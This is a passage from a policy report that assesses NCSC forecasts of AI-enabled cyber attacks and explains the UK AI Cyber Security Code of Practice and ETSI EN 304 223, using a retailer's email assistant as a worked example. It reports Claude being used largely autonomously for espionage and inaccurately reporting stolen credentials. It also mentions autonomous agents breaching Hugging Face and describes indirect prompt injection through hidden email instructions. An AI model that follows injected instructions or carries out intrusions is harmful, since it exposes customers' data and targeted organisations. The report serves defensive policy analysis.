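The NCSC's 2024 judgement that advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025 looks sound. AISI recalled that the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. The NCSC was also right to expect old methods to persist. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began with phishing, misused accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote services. This supports the forecast only modestly, since those methods would probably have remained common without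 AI.

The 2025 assessment's emphasis on finding flaws has held up better. Horne said in November 2026 that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

The NCSC also expected powerful tools to spread to more attackers. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Wider access removes one of the barriers the NCSC had described, though AISI's comparison does not measure how many criminals use the models.

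### Forecasts that were too cautious

Automation advanced faster than the NCSC expected. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and some of the login details Claude reported obtaining did not work. The campaign went well beyond automating a few parts of an attack, but people still chose the targets, which is consistent with the NCSC's claim that humans would need to stay involved.

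The claim looked much weaker by the summer of 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July attacked a real company without a human attacker directing them, and the Zero Energy runs in December needed no human help either. The NCSC had put the chance of full automation by 2027 at 25 to 35%, so the estimate would not be proved wrong if it happened. Its flat statement that skilled attackers would have to remain in the loop is harder to defend. There is still no public evidence that criminals or spies have run a complete advanced attack without human direction, but a lack of technical ability no longer explains why.

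The NCSC also underestimated in 2024 what AI could do inside a network. It predicted minimal or no uplift in lateral movement, but Anthropic said Claude had helped with this in the 2025 campaign. The NCSC may have been wrong partly because it assumed attackers would need to collect their own data and train specialised models, whereas the group Anthropic described used a commercial product. The NCSC did see a realistic possibility that expertise and data would matter less as better models spread, and in 2025 it put more weight on commercial and open-source models.

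### Forecasts that nobody can yet score

The NCSC's most confident prediction, that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, is hard to test. In its 2025 Annual Review, the agency classed 204 of 429 incidents as nationally significant, according to POST. A year later, Constantin reports, it handled 337 and gave 80 that rating. The fall does not support the prediction of more frequent and intense threats, but it does not refute it either, because the figures cover only incidents that reached the NCSC and do not separate attacks that used AI from the rest. Attacks might also have fallen further without AI. The prediction is also hard to test for ransomware, because the NCSC has not published an estimate of how much AI contributed to it.

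There is also no public before-and-after measure of the digital divide, or of how far AI has shortened the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation, though the NCSC takes the second risk seriously enough to advise installing fixes within hours.

The biggest uncertainty is why attackers have not exploited more of the flaws that AI is uncovering. Officials described a surge in discoveries, but Martin reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Defenders may be finding and fixing the flaws first, as the NCSC's argument about structural advantage suggests. Attackers may also have had less access to the strongest models, or may still be doing well enough with stolen passwords and old flaws. If access is the main reason, exploitation should rise when comparable open-weight models arrive, which the NCSC expects in 2027.

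## The 2025 Code of Practice and the European standard made from it

While the NCSC was forecasting attacks, it also worked with DSIT to turn the 2023 advice into requirements. In May 2024 DSIT proposed a voluntary British code, to be followed by an international standard with the same content. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* covered attacks on AI systems and left attackers' use of AI to other policies.

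### The 2024 consultation

DSIT received 123 responses, about two-thirds of them from organisations. According to the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of the 116 respondents who answered the question about the two-part approach agreed with it, 11% opposed it and 9% did not know. Support for the 12 draft principles ranged from 83% for securing the supply chain to 90% for raising staff awareness.

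Respondents were less satisfied with the detail. Of those who answered, 45% thought the draft gave organisations enough detail to improve their security, while 32% thought it did not. DSIT nevertheless wrote that "a majority" had found the detail sufficient. It also commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft of the guide.

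Some opponents saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately. The technology trade association techUK (2024) reported that most members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. DSIT's percentages are of respondents, many of which were trade bodies answering for several members, so the 80% does not show how many companies agreed.

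Cost was another concern. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about it, 62% expected the requirements to affect them financially or in other ways, but very few gave figures. DSIT therefore had little evidence of what compliance would cost a small business.

DSIT removed fixed time periods from the provisions and cut back detailed rules on testing, partly because there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. It made publishing cryptographic hashes a requirement rather than a recommendation, and added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models. It rejected proposals on ethics, bias and wider safety because they fell outside the scope of a security code.

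### Thirteen principles and the people responsible for them

DSIT published the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. Its principles cover an AI system's life from initial planning to retirement.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats<br>2. Design for security as well as function and performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility |
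| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and fixes<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

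Each principle contains numbered provisions, most of which specify who has to act. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System Operators deploy one in their own infrastructure, or do so for a client. Data Custodians control who may use the data and are responsible for its integrity. DSIT originally called them "data controllers", but changed the term after respondents pointed out that it already has a meaning in data protection law. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a bank that trains a fraud detector and runs it on its own servers is both a Developer and a System Operator.

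The Code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. DSIT expects any organisation that chooses to follow the Code to meet at least the requirements. For example, the Code requires System Operators to have disaster recovery plans that cover attacks on AI, but only recommends that they make sure they can restore the system to a known good state.

These conventions make the Code easier to check than the Guidelines, which mostly offer suggestions to providers in general. An auditor can establish whether a Developer has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, as provision 6.4 requires. Other requirements are too broad to check this way. Provision 2.2 requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that their systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". If prompt injection has no complete fix, nobody can meet that requirement literally for a language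 model, and DSIT accepts elsewhere in the Code that some threats will remain unresolved.

The Code also covers some matters more fully than the 2023 text. Four of the five provisions in its principle on human responsibility are recommendations, including one that Developers should make outputs easy for people to assess. The fifth requires an organisation that relies on human oversight to control a risk to build and maintain technical measures that support the oversight. For instance, a firm whose staff approve refunds that an AI assistant recommends might need a screen that shows them the order and the customer's original message as well as the recommendation.

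The duties towards end-users are firmer. System Operators shall tell them how the system will use and store their data, explain its limitations and inform them of security updates. Helping end-users during a security incident is only a recommendation. When an organisation retires a system, it shall involve the Data Custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. Otherwise, a shop that replaces its chatbot might leave years of customers' messages on an unmonitored server.

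### A retailer's customer-service assistant

Suppose a retailer deploys an assistant that reads customers' emails and looks up their orders, using another company's model through an API. The model company is a Developer. The retailer is a System Operator, but it is also a Developer because it has built its own system around the model, and a Data Custodian because it controls the customer records. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which grew out of Sotiropoulos's guide, includes a similar example of a small retailer's chatbot that recommends products and tracks orders.

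Under Provision 2.6, Developers and System Operators shall give an AI system only the access to other systems that it needs to work, and shall assess the risk of that access. The retailer's assistant needs to read incoming emails and view the sender's orders, but not to change delivery addresses or search the whole customer database. A fraudster might send an email with hidden text telling the assistant to find another customer's address. If the order system returns only records from the fraudster's own verified account, the attack fails even when the model follows the instruction.

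ETSI recommends considering what would happen if the assistant used its connections in the wrong order or for an unintended purpose. It also suggests listing every connection and permission and asking a security specialist what harm could come from them. This might take a small retailer an afternoon, and it is probably the most useful of the five measures in this example because it limits the damage from attacks nobody has foreseen.

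Under provision 3.2, the model company shall tell the retailer about threats it cannot resolve, such as indirect prompt injection. The retailer can then plan for them, and it shall pass the information on to end-users, including its staff and customers. An employee can use the warning, for example by checking the original email before acting on the assistant's summary. Customers can do little about a hidden instruction in someone else's message, so the provision informs them more than it protects them.

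Provision 7.3 requires both companies to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. The retailer should not assume that a model that performed well in the supplier's tests will safely handle angry emails about missing parcels. But ETSI's advice for chatbots is less strict. ETSI suggests that a company consult external evaluations or run its own tests, with a focus on major model upgrades. Only reading external evaluations does not meet the provision's requirement to re-run them, though a small business may have no realistic alternative.

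Provision 8.2 addresses poisoned data by requiring developers to record how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. It also recommends that they note the web address and the date and time of collection. If researchers later find that someone tampered with a website during a particular week, the model company can check whether it copied pages from that site that week. If the retailer's assistant uses public material when it answers, such as a courier's web pages, ETSI advises the retailer to document that too.

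The retailer may never see the model company's records, because the Code only recommends that Developers make their documentation available to System Operators. A supplier can therefore follow every requirement in the Code and still decline to say where its training data came from, and the Code gives a small customer no right to demand that information.

Provision 9.2 requires the retailer to test the assistant before deployment, with support from Developers. ETSI's suggestions for a chatbot include checking its accuracy, its performance under heavy use and its resistance to common attacks on language models. The retailer could send the assistant emails containing hidden instructions and see whether it reveals anything about other customers. The retailer is also advised, but not required, to use independent testers with relevant skills. Respondents to DSIT's consultation raised concerns about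 a shortage of these skills.

Even with these controls, an injected instruction might make the assistant, acting within its permissions, promise a refund the customer is not due or give a false delivery date. A new attack might also succeed even though the retailer passed its tests a month earlier. DSIT acknowledges in provision 3.4 that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite the controls. It only recommends continuous monitoring in that provision, although its consultation response said it had made the provision a "shall".

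The Code lets System Operators choose their controls according to cost and their own tolerance for risk, and sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. ETSI, for example, rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a recruitment tool and a low one for a tool that summarises internal documents. An assistant that reads emails from strangers and can reach customers' records is closer to the high-risk case. But the retailer makes that judgement itself, and its customers bear some of the consequences if it is wrong.

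### From a British code to a European Standard

DSIT chose ETSI to develop the standard because industry has a key role there, the process is usually fast and the results are free to download. ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification, TS 104 223, on 23 April 2025, less than three months after DSIT published the Code. ETSI counted 72 "trackable principles" under the 13 main ones. The guide, TR 104 128, followed in May.

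A European Standard needs wider agreement than a specification. ETSI began a three-month approval procedure for the text in September. According to its *A world first* (2026), ETSI gathered comments through the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries. It adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026 (ETSI, 2026). National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Some acted early, including Estonia's, whose version took effect on 31 December 2025.

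The national deadline obliges standards bodies to make the Standard available. It does not oblige any company to follow it.

The Standard's requirements are almost word for word the same as the Code's, but they are numbered differently. Provision 2.6, for example, became 5.1.2-6. One definition in the ETSI text still refers to "the voluntary Code". The approval procedure therefore gave the British text a wider audience and more authority without making its requirements much stricter or more precise.

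A few changes could matter in practice. ETSI added "ongoing maintenance" to the definition of a System Operator, so a contractor that only maintains the retailer's assistant after launch would now clearly have the role. ETSI also left out the Code's table of example organisations, in which DSIT said that businesses that sell AI models without developing or deploying them were probably out of scope. Finally, it added notes explaining that Developers can be "providers" under the EU AI Act, and that System Operators can be "deployers", or providers if they change the system.

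The British Code has been slower to change. DSIT promised to update it to match the Standard, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in January 2026 that this would happen soon. In May, the web page for the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) still showed no updates since publication. The requirements are so similar that the delay probably causes companies little trouble beyond having to use two sets of provision numbers.

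The guide gives examples of how different organisations might meet each provision. Its scenarios include chatbots, a fraud detector, a large model sold through an API and a small organisation that releases its own model. ETSI presents the examples as suggestions, so a company can meet a provision in another way. Some give smaller organisations more practical advice, such as recording risk assessments on an internal wiki instead of adopting a full corporate risk framework.

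A planned document, TS 104 216, is supposed to explain how to assess whether a system conforms to the Standard. ETSI already refers readers of the Standard to it, but in January 2026 techUK described it as still in development. Without an agreed method, two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same system. In its guide, ETSI tells chatbot developers to ask their suppliers for evidence of compliance, but suppliers can choose what evidence to offer, and a small retailer may struggle to judge it.

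ETSI is also preparing a report on generative AI, TR 104 159, which will cover deepfakes, misinformation and copyright as well as confidentiality. The report would extend ETSI's work to subjects that DSIT kept out of the Code. ETSI plans to make it more prescriptive where necessary.

### Does anyone have to comply?

No law requires the retailer to follow the Code or the Standard. Companies could still have practical reasons to follow them if large customers demanded compliance, public bodies included it in contracts or independent assessors issued certificates. Some respondents asked for a certification scheme and for the government to promote the Code through its own purchasing. DSIT replied that it was working with colleagues on procurement and talking to the certification industry, but did not commit to either proposal.

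Evidence of uptake is thin. A study commissioned by DSIT found that a significant number of British firms offer security services that correspond to parts of the Code, but this does not show how many companies have bought help with compliance. A year after publication, techUK reported that DSIT was looking to "raise awareness and broaden the adoption" of the Standard. ETSI gave no number of adopters in its announcement that month or in its longer article in May.

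The Standard's connection with the EU AI Act is looser than the name "European Standard" suggests. Under EU law, a company that follows a harmonised standard, which is one the European Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's Standard gives "None" under directives or regulations. In May 2026, ETSI described the Standard as "positioned to support" the Act's cyber security provisions, but acknowledged that a committee of two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, was responsible for the standards that would underpin the Act.

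Following EN 304 223 may therefore help a company prepare for the Act, but it does not prove compliance. ETSI published a comparison of its work with the Act in May 2025, which could help a company find gaps. The retailer's assistant probably falls outside the Act's high-risk categories, so the Act's detailed cyber security requirements would not apply to it.

DSIT made an economic case for a voluntary baseline, arguing that a successful attack would cost an organisation more than good security and that AI suppliers could use compliance to stand out from competitors. It also considered regulation burdensome, particularly for smaller companies, and wanted international agreement on the requirements first. The government did promise binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI, but those rules would not apply to most of the organisations the Code addresses, such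 as the retailer.

The NCSC staff who complained that the market does not reward security identified a weakness in DSIT's economic argument. An attack may well cost more in total than preventing it would, but the company that would pay for prevention does not bear the whole loss. If the assistant leaks home addresses, the customers suffer much of the harm, and the model company may lose nothing. A supplier also cannot easily stand out through better security when buyers have no reliable way to compare suppliers' claims.

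A voluntary code can still be a step towards law. The UK took a similar route with internet-connected consumer products. It published a voluntary code in 2018, ETSI published a European Standard in 2020, and since April 2024 British law has banned easily guessable default passwords on these products. Starting with voluntary standards gave companies time to adapt and showed ministers which requirements were clear enough to enforce. But the law adopted only a few of the code's recommendations, and a password rule is far easier to check than a requirement to withstand attacks on a language model.

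In late 2026, a plan to consult on liability for insecure products raised the possibility of a different approach. Liability would make a company pay for some of the harm its insecure product causes, giving it a reason to invest in security without a regulator inspecting every system. It would also address the weakness in DSIT's argument more directly than another guide or standard could. But a consultation may not lead to a law, and the rules would have to settle who is responsible when several companies contribute to one AI system.

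The Code's division of roles could help answer that question. After a leak, a court could ask whether the model company had disclosed the threat of prompt injection and whether the retailer had given the assistant more access than it needed. Suppliers might, however, treat a warning under provision 3.2 as a way to pass liability to their customers. A fair rule would have to consider whether the retailer could realistically have acted on the warning and whether the supplier had done what it could to make the attack harder.
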